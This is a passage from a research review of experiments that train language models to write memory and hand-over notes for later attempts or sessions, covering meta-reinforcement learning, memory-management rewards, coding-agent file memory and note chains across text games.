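For language models, the closest counterpart comes from meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a model to learn new tasks quickly. An outer loop updates the model's parameters over many tasks. In the inner loop, its parameters stay fixed, and the model learns within one task from the record of its earlier attempts.

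Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained models this way using a method called LaMer. The model gets up to three attempts at the same problem, each from the same starting position. After a failed attempt, the model is prompted to identify its mistakes and write an improved plan. The next attempt begins with this reflection and the record of earlier moves in the context window. The series ends as soon as an attempt succeeds. Jiang and colleagues call each attempt an episode, but here the whole series counts as one episode, because reward from a later attempt can change the update for an earlier one.

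The return for an action at step t of attempt n is

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ + γ_traj g₀⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ + γ_traj² g₀⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾ + …

where gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the ordinary return from that step to the end of the attempt, and g₀ is the return of a whole later attempt. The factor γ_traj does the job of the training weight v. It was 0.6 in the main experiments, and a success earned 10 points. Leaving aside any discounting within an attempt, the moves of a failed first attempt earn 6 points if the second attempt succeeds and 3.6 if only the third does. Under ordinary training they would earn nothing.

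LaMer's training rewards the reflection only for the result of the next attempt, much as the two-session gradient rewards the Redis line for the result of the later session. *Mosaic* (2026) and *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) extend credit over one long task instead of repeated attempts at a short one. *Mosaic* applies the final result to every part of a search task, including the summaries that carry it from one context window to the next. *Don't Lose the Thread* gives all the parts of a task one shared advantage.

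To compare the two kinds of training fairly, Jiang and colleagues allowed each up to 24 attempts per group. LaMer sampled eight series of up to three attempts, and ordinary training sampled 24 separate attempts. Both started from Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, and otherwise used the same settings. The strongest baseline was GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken in the same state.

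The tasks were Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; MineSweeper, on a six-by-six board with three hidden mines; and Webshop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within one, two and three attempts. Reflexion is the untrained model prompted to reflect.

| Task and attempts allowed | Untrained, no reflection | Reflexion | GRPO | GiGPO | LaMer |
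|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, one | 6.8 | 6.4 | 22.9 | 41.6 | 42.4 |
| Sokoban, two | 9.8 | 9.8 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 52.0 |
| Sokoban, three | 12.9 | 12.1 | 27.0 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper, one | 4.5 | 5.5 | 36.3 | 52.0 | 44.1 |
| MineSweeper, two | 6.6 | 7.2 | 40.0 | 54.9 | 66.4 |
| MineSweeper, three | 8.6 | 9.8 | 40.4 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop, one | 1.4 | 2.7 | 72.9 | 73.4 | 67.8 |
| Webshop, two | 2.1 | 3.3 | 73.0 | 74.6 | 84.4 |
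| Webshop, three | 2.3 | 3.5 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

After three attempts, LaMer is ahead of GiGPO by about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The abstract gives 11 points for Sokoban and swaps the figures for MineSweeper and Webshop.) Most of the difference comes from second attempts. On MineSweeper, LaMer solved about 40 per cent of the boards it had failed on its first attempt, while GiGPO solved about 6 per cent of its own. Training on single attempts had made the GiGPO model's play more uniform, so it tended to repeat itself, while the LaMer model kept more of the untrained model's variety.

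LaMer's first-attempt scores were 8 points lower than GiGPO's on MineSweeper and 6 points lower on Webshop. It seems to give up some early success for more success later. If a second-attempt success is worth γ_traj times a first-attempt success, and a third-attempt success is worth γ_traj² times as much, LaMer's results in the table are better than GiGPO's when γ_traj is above about 0.36 on MineSweeper and about 0.33 on Webshop. Below those values, GiGPO's are better. LaMer was trained with γ_traj set to 0.6, and at that value its results are better on both tasks, as expected if the model had adapted to its reward.

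LaMer's first attempts might have suffered simply because the model had less practice at starting a problem with no notes. Its groups contained eight first attempts, while GiGPO's contained 24. The first-attempt loss also did not appear with a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. With that model, LaMer's first attempts were better than GiGPO's on both Sokoban and MineSweeper, and it still led after three attempts, by 14 and 23 points.

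### How much of the gain comes from the reward

In the comparison above, LaMer's reward reached further than GiGPO's, but its model could also read its reflections and earlier moves when it tried again, which GiGPO's could not. Jiang and colleagues also tested GiGPO's model with access to both. Its success rate within three attempts rose to 47.9 per cent on Sokoban and 60.4 per cent on MineSweeper, and fell slightly to 74.0 per cent on Webshop. This left LaMer ahead by 8, 14 and 15 points respectively. Access to memory thus explains about a third of the original gap on Sokoban, a quarter on MineSweeper and none of it on Webshop.

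Even this comparison is slightly unequal, because the LaMer model had practised writing and reading reflections and the GiGPO model hadn't. That practice could matter, since the untrained model wrote a reflection whenever the prompt asked for one but solved about as many problems after three attempts as it did without reflections. Its plans helped it little, either because they were poor or because it couldn't follow them. Some of LaMer's gain may therefore come from writing or reading notes better, which would increase s, the effort a note saves in the earlier inequality. A larger s makes notes more worthwhile at any value of the later-session weight w, so we can't conclude from the gain that w has changed.

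The experiment on what the model carries forward supports this reading. Jiang and colleagues trained versions that kept only the earlier moves, only the reflections, or both:

| Kept between attempts | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier moves only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

These are success rates within three attempts. Reflections alone did best on all three tasks, perhaps because they give shorter and more focused guidance, as Jiang and colleagues suggest. On Sokoban, the version with only the earlier moves scored below GiGPO's 44.1, even though that version's reward covered the whole series of attempts. Sokoban's board is fully visible, so a failed attempt reveals nothing new about it, and the model does better next time by understanding what went wrong. In a lost game of MineSweeper, the model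 does gain information, because it has seen the numbers it revealed before hitting a mine. The version with only the earlier moves beat GiGPO by a wide margin on MineSweeper and Webshop. A longer reward horizon seems to help only if the model can carry something useful from one attempt to the next.

Jiang and colleagues also varied γ_traj. An intermediate value of 0.6 gave the best results within three attempts on Sokoban and Webshop, while 0.9 was best on MineSweeper. A higher γ_traj, which puts more weight on later attempts, was thus not always better, even when success was measured over all three attempts. One plausible reason is that a first move is only loosely connected to what happens two attempts later, so a larger γ_traj adds more noise to that move's return.

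Training with this method also took about twice as long as training with separate attempts, because attempts in a series have to run one after another, each starting from what the last one left. A trainer who wanted to reward notes in coding work would face the same delay, and the attempts would be much longer.

### Rewarding the last attempt

A trainer can push further in the same direction and ignore early success altogether. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, start from the aim that only the last attempt in a series should count. They reward each attempt with its improvement over the one before. If R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the scores of three attempts, the rewards add up to

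R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

An agent that maximised this sum would give up any amount of success in the first two attempts for a better third one. The return used in training discounted later attempts by a factor of 0.6, as LaMer did, so it still rewarded success in the first attempt. That attempt's score enters the return for its own moves twice, with weights of 1 and −0.6, which leaves a net weight of 0.4.

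Apart from the reward, the setup resembles LaMer's. The model is again Qwen3-4B, but it can now reason at length before it acts. It makes three attempts per series, with series in groups of eight, and reads its own reflections from earlier attempts. Yang and colleagues added two games with opponents, noughts and crosses and a small form of poker, in which the model faces one opponent for a whole series and has to work out how that opponent plays. Their "population-based training" uses a pool of fixed opponents and, unlike Krueger's experiments, has no outer loop that selects among learners.

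The MAGE model started slowly but improved over repeated attempts. On Sokoban it solved 40.6 per cent of the puzzles at the first attempt and 77.3 per cent by the end of a longer series of attempts. On Webshop it rose from 66.4 to 100 per cent within five attempts, although it had been given at most three in training. In noughts and crosses it reached 67.2 per cent, compared with 60.2 for LaMer and 41.4 for GiGPO.

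Yang and colleagues come closest to changing only the horizon. They kept the series of attempts and the reflections, and compared three rewards: improvement, LaMer's cumulative return, and each attempt's own score with nothing passed back from later attempts. Models rewarded only for the current attempt still improved from one attempt to the next, but they ended lower than models rewarded for improvement. This fits the earlier point that training can teach an agent to use a note without rewarding it for writing one. It also means that some of the skill in these experiments would develop without a longer horizon.

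The cumulative return did less well here than LaMer's own results would suggest. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, it reached 89.8 per cent, close to the improvement reward's 91.4. On Webshop it gained only about 0.8 points over a series. In the main comparison, Yang and colleagues' run of LaMer also finished below GiGPO, with 70.3 per cent against 79.7 on Webshop and 68.8 against 71.9 on Sokoban. Jiang and colleagues had found LaMer clearly ahead on both.

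Some of these differences are small. Every success rate in the main table is a multiple of 1/128 after rounding, so the tests probably had 128 problems each. If so, the Sokoban difference is four puzzles, the ALFWorld difference between the two rewards is two tasks, and LaMer's shortfall on Webshop is twelve tasks, a little under two standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. The different use of reasoning may also have affected the results, since Jiang and colleagues had turned it off during training. Still, LaMer's advantage disappeared when another group ran the method, so the evidence for it is weaker than LaMer's table alone would suggest. There is better support for the conclusion that passing reward back from later attempts can change what a model does in earlier ones, by an amount that depends heavily on the form of the reward and on the task.

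### From a repeated game to an unprompted note

Whether such training changes a general disposition depends on how far its effects extend beyond the training problems. Jiang and colleagues tested their models on Sokoban puzzles with more boxes and MineSweeper boards with more mines than in training. Models trained with LaMer still did better than those trained the ordinary way, by 10 points on the hardest Sokoban puzzles and 5 on the hardest MineSweeper boards. In ALFWorld, they trained models on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. The LaMer models solved 81.0 per cent of the tasks that involved cooling an object, against 58.1 per cent for ordinary training, and 50.2 per cent of the tasks that involved moving two objects, against 36.0 per cent.

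In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on five games, including Wordle, Hangman and Blackjack, and tested them on two others, navigating an unknown maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The reward was the number of successes in a series of three attempts, and GRPO compared whole series with each other. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way matched GPT-5.2 on the new games and did much better than the same model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on a longer horizon apparently taught it something general about using a first attempt to prepare for the next.

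However, Lin and colleagues' models didn't write notes. The full record of earlier attempts stayed in the context window, and there were no prompts to reflect. The models learned to act in ways that uncover useful information, which helps later attempts but is different from recording what they already know. An agent that has just found the Redis setting doesn't need to explore further. It has to decide whether to spend effort saving a note for its successor, which will start without the record.

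LaMer's prompt asks the model for a reflection after every failed attempt, so the model would write one even if it put no weight on the next attempt. In the earlier inequality, this sets the write cost c to roughly zero. The experiment also makes p close to 1, because the next attempt has the same starting position and goal, so almost any correct lesson will apply. A later coding session may have a different task, so the agent has to guess which facts will matter. *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026) includes a task closer to that situation. An agent furnishes a living room over six shopping sessions, and what it should buy in the second depends on a material it noted in the first.

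The timing also differs, because LaMer's series stops when an attempt succeeds, so the model never writes anything after a success. The Redis line belongs after the tests have passed, when the agent could stop. A failed attempt also gives the model an obvious reason to plan, since it is about to face the same problem again. LaMer's training would neither reward nor penalise a model for writing down a discovery it no longer needs.

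For these reasons, the language-model experiments don't show that training on single tasks removes a habit of taking notes. Jiang and colleagues measured success, as did Yang and colleagues, but neither group counted how often a model wrote something without being asked before and after ordinary training. The model trained with GiGPO may have lost such a habit or never had one. Krueger's agents could choose freely between a benefit now and a larger one later, and under plain policy-gradient training they learned to take the benefit now. But each agent started as a single random number, so training had no habits from human text to overcome.

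## Training language models to write memory

A trainer can reward a note for being useful later only if the training episode lasts until the note is used. This is easy with conversations. The model writes memory while it reads a series of sessions, then the trainer asks it questions about those sessions and rewards it for correct answers. Several groups have trained models this way since 2025, and one has extended the method to coding agents that keep notes in ordinary files.

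### Rewarding a write by a later answer

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-R1*, trained a memory writer on LoCoMo, a collection of ten long conversations that each run to about 600 turns over many sessions. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model picks out a fact worth remembering from the latest turn of the conversation.
2. A search finds related entries in the memory store.
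3. The memory manager, which is the model in training, adds the fact as a new entry, updates an existing entry, deletes one or does nothing.
4. A separate answering model receives a question, together with entries retrieved from the store.
5. The manager earns a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference, and 0 otherwise.

The answering model stays frozen while the manager trains, so the manager can raise its reward only by leaving better memory behind.

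For example, a man mentions that he has adopted a dog named Buddy, and in a later session that he has adopted another named Scout. An untrained manager may mistake the second remark for a correction, delete Buddy and add Scout. The answering model will then give the wrong number when asked how many dogs he has. Suppose the trainer samples eight operations from the same starting memory, of which five merge the two facts and three overwrite the old one. If merging leads to a correct answer, with a reward of 1, and overwriting to a wrong one, with a reward of 0, the mean reward is 0.625. Merging has an advantage of +0.375 before division, and overwriting has −0.625. Training therefore makes merging more probable, even though merging had no benefit until someone asked about the dogs. Because the manager has no other job for a write to delay, writing has almost no downside.

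Yan and colleagues trained their system on the 152 questions about a single conversation and tested it on eight other conversations. With Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model, it reached an F1 score of 45.02 out of 100 (F1 measures word overlap between an answer and the reference). Mem0, in which an untrained model follows instructions to choose among the same four operations, reached 30.41. Some of this gain came from better reading, because they also trained the answering model to pick out the useful entries from up to 60.

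*Memory-R2* separates writing memory from reading it. Training only the part that builds the memory raised F1 by about 19 points, from 26.4 to 45.2 with an untrained 7-billion-parameter answering model and from 30.6 to 49.7 with a fixed 120-billion-parameter one.

In Wang, Takanobu and colleagues' (2025) *Mem-α*, the questions come only after the model has read an entire history. The model reads it in chunks and can insert, update or delete entries after each chunk. Its reward for the operations on chunk t is

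r_t = r₁ + r₂,ₜ + βr₃ + γr₄,ₜ

where r₁ is typically the share of questions answered correctly at the end, r₂,ₜ the share of operations that ran without error, r₃ a reward for keeping the memory short, and r₄,ₜ the share of operations that another language model judged valid. Here γ is just a weight and has nothing to do with discounting. The term r₃ equals 1 minus the length of the memory divided by the length of the history, so it acts as a write cost. A 300-token entry in a 30,000-token history lowers it by 0.01. The entry has to improve the answers by enough to make up for that, unless r₄,ₜ already rewards it for looking sensible.

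The model was trained on histories of at most 30,000 tokens but managed memory well on histories of more than 400,000. Wang and colleagues conclude that it learned general principles of memory management. The transfer is good evidence of a general skill, but it is weak evidence of how much weight the model gives to distant payoffs. At each step the model sees only the current chunk and the memory so far, so a step near the start of a very long history looks much like one near the start of a short history. The model can therefore succeed by repeating what it learned, without looking any further ahead.

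### Working out which write helped

Mem-α gives every operation in a history the same reward, r₁, which makes the learning signal for a single write very weak. As a rough example, suppose a history has 32 sessions with five questions about each, or 160 questions in all. A write that preserves the answer to one question raises the final score by 1/160, or about 0.6 percentage points. The other 159 answers also vary between attempts, for reasons unrelated to that write. If each is right half the time, independently of the rest, their variation gives the score a standard deviation of about 3.9 points, about six times the effect of the write.

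If the trainer instead scores each session's writes only on the five questions about that session, the same write adds 20 points to the score. The other four questions add noise with a standard deviation of 20 points. The trainer then needs about one fortieth as many attempts to detect the write's effect.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemBuilder*, get this benefit by asking questions right after each session. Before reinforcement learning starts, a stronger model reads every session along with related earlier memories and writes questions about it. During training, the model being trained processes a session. Another model then answers the prepared questions from the resulting memory, and the share of correct answers becomes the reward. The reward is therefore available before the end of the history. However, the episode is now only one session long, and the reward depends on a guess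 about what will matter later. If the question writer overlooked the Redis address, the model would get no reward for saving it.

Shen and colleagues also address how to assign credit within a session. Their model keeps four kinds of memory: a profile of the user, dated events, facts and procedures. The profile is always visible to the model. For the other three, the trainer counts how often the answers drew on each kind, and multiplies the update for the most-used kind by a factor greater than 1. The multiplier increases the penalty after a bad attempt as well as the reinforcement after a good one.

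A four-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 84.23 per cent of the LoCoMo questions correctly, although it had trained only on a different set of conversations. It did better than Claude 4.5 Sonnet in the same role, after first learning to imitate Claude's memory operations. Before this imitation stage, it often produced malformed operations, such as events without dates, which gave reinforcement learning little useful signal. The comparison with Claude tests the whole training procedure, so it does not show how much the questions after each session contributed.

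*Memory-R2* addresses the difficulty of comparing attempts once their memories differ. An attempt may do badly on session 20 because it deleted something in session 3. The method first runs several complete attempts and scores each final memory separately on the questions about each session. It then picks some sessions at random, restores the memory that one attempt had just before each of them, and reruns the session several times from there. Because the reruns of a session start from identical memory, the trainer can compare their writes fairly. The trainer scores the reruns immediately after the session, so those scores don't reflect any damage to the memory in later sessions, but the scores from the complete attempts do.

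When standard GRPO replaced this method, F1 fell from 49.67 to 46.62 and the share of required evidence missing from the memory rose from 6.7 to 10.2 per cent. Fairer credit assignment helped, but standard GRPO achieved most of the gain over the untrained writer without it.

The length of the training histories mattered far more. *Memory-R2* normally trains on up to 8 sessions, then 16, then 32. When training started directly with 32, F1 on the validation questions rose to 0.47 and then fell to 0.27, while the share of missing evidence rose from under 10 to over 70 per cent. This version scored 24.12 on the test questions, compared with 30.6 for the untrained writer with the same answering model. So reinforcement learning can make a model worse at writing memory even when the reward covers all the later sessions. In this case, early mistakes carried over into every later session and corrupted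 both the memory and the credit assignment.

After successful training, the 3-billion-parameter model wrote fewer tokens at each step of building its memory, and a moderate penalty on memory size led to better answers than no penalty. A model that gives more weight to the future may therefore leave shorter notes.

### Ordinary files as memory

The memory writers described so far only managed memory, whereas a coding agent has to choose between writing a note and getting on with its task. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) come closer to that situation in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, on four kinds of task: a series of six linked purchases, a software repair, a research question and the development of a machine-learning model. The agent has a shell and a folder that survives when its context is replaced. Before each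 replacement, the environment prompts it to save its progress in a file of at most 8,192 bytes. After the replacement, the agent has to open this file itself. It can also keep other notes.

Writing a note uses one of the 30 to 42 actions allowed per episode, and a valid note earns no direct reward. In the repair and research tasks, the trainer applies a small penalty when a requested save fails. Any reward for a useful note must come from later success on the task, which counts in full because the discount factor is 1.

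Each of the six purchases in the shopping task is called a session, but all six belong to one training episode. The agent may learn a customer's preferred colour in the first session and need it in the fourth, after the environment has cleared the earlier conversation. The first five correct purchases earn 1/7 each and the last earns 2/7, and a wrong purchase ends the episode. A note that prevents a mistake at the fourth purchase can therefore save up to 4/7 of the total reward, and writing it takes one action.

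The table gives percentage success rates on new tasks. All three trained versions started from the same model and received the same number of updates. One keeps information in files, one in compaction summaries (the method of Li and colleagues), and one through six dedicated memory tools.

| Task | Untrained | Trained with files | Trained with compaction | Trained with memory tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
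| Shopping | 11.6 | 97.1 | 97.5 | 16.7 |
| Software repair | 10.9 | 26.6 | 19.5 | 26.6 |
| Research question | 36.7 | 55.5 | 50.8 | 28.1 |
| Model development | 10.2 | 38.3 | 24.2 | 29.7 |
| Average | 17.4 | 54.4 | 48.0 | 25.3 |

Luo and colleagues also found that the agent trained with files increasingly wrote useful notes without being required to. It saved something beyond the required file, and later retrieved and used it, in 8.0 per cent of episodes in the first quarter of training and 20.9 per cent in the last. Emptying the trained agent's memory files at the first context replacement lowered average success by 14.1 points, and substituting notes from another task lowered it by 11.5.

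The agent with special memory tools tried to use them only 53 times in about 262,000 responses during training, and 49 of those attempts were malformed. Yet it did as well on software repair as the agent with files. Memory may therefore have contributed little to the improvement on repairs, whereas the shopping task was almost impossible without it.

Attempts to use these tools also became rarer, falling from 45 in the first quarter of training to 6, 1 and 1 in the later quarters. The earlier formula would predict this, because a failed call uses up an action and brings no later benefit, so training makes such calls less common. The reward here covered the whole episode, but the model could not make a working call. Someone who saw only the decline in memory writes could easily have blamed a short horizon.

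In another experiment, Luo and colleagues left the rewards alone but stopped the updates from reinforcing or discouraging any response that used the memory files. Average success was 21.1 per cent, barely above the untrained model. Learning from the memory actions clearly mattered, but this result probably overstates how much the content of the notes contributed. An agent that has not learned to save a valid file wastes actions on retries, and in the shopping task it never receives the next request. The agent with memory tools had almost no memory and still did better, at 25.3 per cent.

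A save can also be valid but useless. In one episode, the agent was developing a model when its context was about to be replaced, and it saved the template with the blanks unfilled, including the placeholder for the next action. It recovered because its unfinished program was still in the folder, and it was able to find and fix the program's bug.

The follow-up, *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II*, keeps the file memory but replaces the task reward. A frozen teacher model with 27 billion parameters scores every token that the smaller model writes, including those in its notes, and training moves the smaller model towards what the teacher finds probable. On a revised set of five kinds of task, average success rose from 45.3 to 64.6 per cent. The earlier method, retrained on the same tasks with task rewards, reached 54.2. It improved four kinds of task but made model development worse, from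 46.1 to 38.3 per cent. (The untrained model starts much higher than in the earlier study because the tasks and the tool format changed.)

The teacher scores each word of a note as the smaller model writes it, so the feedback doesn't have to wait for the note to prove useful. Most of the improvement disappeared when the trainers ignored the scores on memory tokens, but success stayed at 63.3 per cent when they ignored the scores on the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The smaller model therefore learned a good deal about what to write without any reward from later success.

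The teacher had no special training in memory, but when given two notes, one about the current task and one about another task, it assigned a higher probability to the relevant one 76.5 per cent of the time. This test is easier than predicting which facts will be useful in a future session, but the result suggests that the teacher's training had given it some ability to identify what belongs in a note.

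*Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* also reports that the trained model still succeeded 62.6 per cent of the time when it was not instructed to save progress, so its performance depended little on that instruction. However, the model was still working on an unfinished task and would need the notes itself.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that memory in their study lasts for only one episode and serves only one user. The environment deletes the folder when the episode ends, so a note written just before the final submission is never read. It can't raise the reward and may lower it. By the earlier formula, this kind of training encourages notes in the middle of a task but not at the end, which is when the Redis line should be written. In the conversation experiments, the questions come after the last session, so even the final writes can earn reward.

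### One task across several context windows

*Don't Lose the Thread* lets the agent decide when to clear its context, whereas the environment controls this in the study by Luo and colleagues. Its method, CORAL, gives the agent one tool for recording plans and verified facts and another for clearing everything except those records. The agent researches questions on the web, and the paper counts each reset as the start of a new episode. But the final answer determines the reward equally for all the stretches separated by resets, so this report counts them as a single episode.

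The model, Qwen3-8B, answered 20.4 per cent of the questions in the GAIA benchmark correctly when it was only prompted to use the tools. Supervised training on about 3,200 examples, most of them web searches in which Claude Sonnet 4 used the tools, raised this to 41.6 per cent. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 42.8 per cent. Each figure averages eight runs, and this last gain of 1.2 points is smaller than its standard error of about 1.4 points. The standard deviation between runs fell from 3.5 to 1.9 points, so the results became more consistent. The gain was larger on the hardest questions, but there were only 12 of those.

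Sharing the reward across resets had little chance to help, because the trained agent seldom reset its context. It averaged 0.21 resets per question, compared with 4.3 for the prompted model, so at least 79 per cent of its test runs had none. The untrained model had also written many notes that were not much use to it. Calls to the recording tool fell from 20.6 per question to 3.9 after supervised training and 4.1 after reinforcement learning, while accuracy doubled.

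Commercial developers such as OpenAI and Cursor also train models across several context windows. In the table's compaction column, such training raises success on the shopping task from 11.6 to 97.5 per cent. It teaches a model to keep the information it needs to finish the current task.

This training gives no credit for anything that happens after the task. While the tests are still failing, the agent has good reason to put the Redis address in its summary, because it may need the address again after the next compaction. Once the tests pass and the trainer computes the reward, the address has no further value in training. Adding a hundred more context windows to the task would not change this. Rewarding a note that helps with a different task next week would still require the two-session scoring described earlier.

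### Whether the gains reveal earlier damage

These experiments show that models can learn to write better memory when later results determine the reward. Models would improve in this way whether ordinary training, which lacks such rewards, had taught them to neglect memory or had just never taught them to write useful notes, so the improvement doesn't establish which happened.

Much of what went wrong before training looks like a lack of skill. Models produced malformed operations, mistook the mention of a second dog for a correction about the first, or recorded much that didn't help. Imitation accounts for nearly all of CORAL's improvement. Imitation could also have restored a habit that earlier reinforcement learning had weakened, but the results can be explained without assuming this.

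The untrained models already wrote memory. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II*, memory actions made up 21.6 per cent of everything the untrained model did with ordinary files, so earlier training had clearly not eliminated the habit. However, these agents had instructions to save their progress, and a habit of leaving notes unprompted could have weakened unnoticed.

The choice of starting models also makes it hard to tell whether the developers' training did any damage. Yan and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and the others started with released models that their developers had already trained, and compared them with the same models after training on memory. Finding out what the developers' training had done would require a version of the same model from before it learned to complete tasks by reinforcement learning, and none of the comparisons described here includes one.

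The gains also don't show that the later-session weight w was low at first or rose afterwards. In the conversation experiments, the model loses nothing by writing except small length penalties, so it never has to choose between present and future benefits. Luo's agents do have to choose, because writing a note uses up an action, but they can learn to choose well by discovering that notes help them finish. The gains may come from better notes alone, as with LaMer's trained reflections. How much a note can help a successor with a different task depends on what can be put into words and whether the successor reads it.

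## Experiments on handing work to a later session

A model undervalues a note when it treats the note as worth less than it is. In the inequality from the first section, a note is worth p × s − h, where p is the chance that a later session needs the note, s is the effort the note then saves, and h is the burden it adds. Experiments on handovers measure s and h by giving one session's notes to the next and comparing the result with that of a session without notes. They also show how well models write notes when asked.

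### A game that takes several lives to understand

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games, called worlds, whose rules the player has to discover. In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show the correct dial settings. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it, but only if the dials match those settings and the player has made one further move first. If three moves go by without a correct completion, everything stops. None of these rules appear on the screen. One play-through, called a life, allows 13 to 60 moves, depending on the world. Its score is the number of marks the player reaches out of five, and the fifth mark is the goal.

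Liu designed the worlds so that a good note would help a lot. Each world has sixteen versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values. Consecutive lives use different versions, so a note has to state rules to be valuable, since a recorded route is almost useless. The rules of every world fit into 300 characters. The reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reached the goal in 0.6 per cent of lives without a note and in 95.8 per cent with a note written by the world's designer. Liu kept only worlds where this model did badly without the note and well with it, which accounts for part of the gap.

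In the main comparison, a single agent played eight lives of a world and kept its whole history, while a chain of eight agents played one life each. After each life in the chain, the agent wrote a note of at most 300 characters for the next agent, which received nothing else. The table gives average marks, taken over lives five to eight for the chain and the single agent.

| Model | No note | Chain of notes | Single agent | Designer's note | Share of gain lost |
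|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

The last column divides the gap between the single agent and the chain by what the single agent gained over having no note. (DeepSeek's results for the chain and the single agent cover 31 of the worlds.)

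The models' own notes clearly helped, adding 0.6 to 1.9 marks per life, but the designer's note helped more in the same amount of space. The notes by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced 69 and 60 per cent of the designer's note's improvement, and the other four models' notes produced 18 to 30 per cent. For four of the six models, the chain after eight generations had reached the level that the single agent reached after about four lives. For GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek, it had reached the single agent's level after two and a half to three lives.

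Liu adapted the design from an experiment by Tessler and colleagues, in which people played unfamiliar video games in chains, each leaving a message for the next player. The chains learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. But each person in a chain had two lives and could pass a route on to the next player, so comparing the two experiments does not show that people write better notes than models.

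### Where the knowledge is lost

Unlike the single-agent setup, the chain brings in a new agent after every life, gives it only 300 characters about the past, and has each writer work from the previous note instead of from what happened. Liu ran two more chains to separate the effects of these differences. In one, the next agent still got only 300 characters, but the writer could read the full record of every earlier life. In the other, nobody wrote notes, and each new agent received the full record.

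On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most, the ordinary chain averaged 1.65 marks. This rose to 3.47 when the writer could read the record and to 4.29 when the next player received it, while the single agent averaged 4.24. The total loss therefore splits as follows:

4.24 − 1.65 = (4.24 − 4.29) + (4.29 − 3.47) + (3.47 − 1.65) = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

Changing the agent did not lower the score. Fitting the record into 300 characters once lowered it by 0.82 marks, and writing each note from the previous one lowered it by 1.82, or 70 per cent of the total loss. Access to the record recovered 82 per cent of the loss on GPT-6 Astra's ten worst worlds and 40 per cent on GPT-5.6 Terra's.

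These percentages are probably somewhat too high. The chain's worst results were partly bad luck, so a new run in those worlds with a different kind of note would have done better even if the note itwere no improvement. The result for all 56 worlds avoids this problem. Access to the record raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score across them from 3.77 to 4.16, recovering 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or about 60 per cent.

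Liu also had another model check each note against a list of the world's rules. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated 30 per cent of the rules correctly after one life and 50 per cent from the fifth on. When a note had a rule right, the next note kept it 89 per cent of the time, but a rule missing from one note appeared in the next only 14 per cent of the time. On the ten worst worlds, true rules made up 16 per cent of the text in GPT-6.1 Sol's late notes and false claims 18 per cent. Another 65 per cent described events in a single game, which are of little use to a player in a different version.

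Liu's explanation is that some rules become visible only when someone compares several lives. An agent that has seen only one life doesn't know which observations will matter, so its note leaves out ones that later agents need and can't recover. A longer note partly avoids this because it has room for observations that nobody can interpret yet. Allowing 1,500-character notes raised GPT-6.1 Sol's ordinary chain from 1.65 to 3.83 on the ten worst worlds.

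### Inability or indifference

A model that cared little about its successor would also write poor notes, so the loss alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The design of Liu's experiment makes inability the more likely explanation. Liu asked every writer for a note after the life had ended, so writing used no moves and could not lower the writer's score. In the terms used earlier, c was close to zero, so an agent with even a small later-session weight w had reason to write as well as it could.

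Access to the record then changed what the writer knew but not what it stood to gain. The request and the limit stayed the same, but on the twelve worlds that Liu had graded, GPT-6.1 Sol's late notes stated 47 per cent of the rules correctly with the record and 24 per cent without it. A writer indifferent to later payoffs would have had no more reason to study eight lives than one.

Instructions made much less difference. On its ten worst worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 1.65 to 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the previous note, and fell to 1.57 when he asked for a list of what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open. At 1,500 characters, asking the writer to mark what it had verified and record what it couldn't explain lowered the score from 3.83 to 3.49. If the models could have written better notes with more effort, more explicit requests should have helped.

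The loss was also larger in worlds that were harder to work out. In the 13 worlds that GPT-6.1 Sol solved within two lives as a single agent, the chain lost 0.03 marks. It lost 0.62 in the 20 worlds that took three or four lives, and 1.01 in the 23 that took longer or that it never solved. If the model were indifferent to later sessions, its notes for the easy worlds should have been poor too.

Indifference to the later session could still explain part of the loss. Notes from writers who had the full record still scored 0.72 to 0.92 marks lower than the record itself, and a more careful writer might have fitted more into the 300 characters. However, several of the designers' own notes stated every rule and still failed until someone reworded them, so writing a usable note of that length is difficult in itself.

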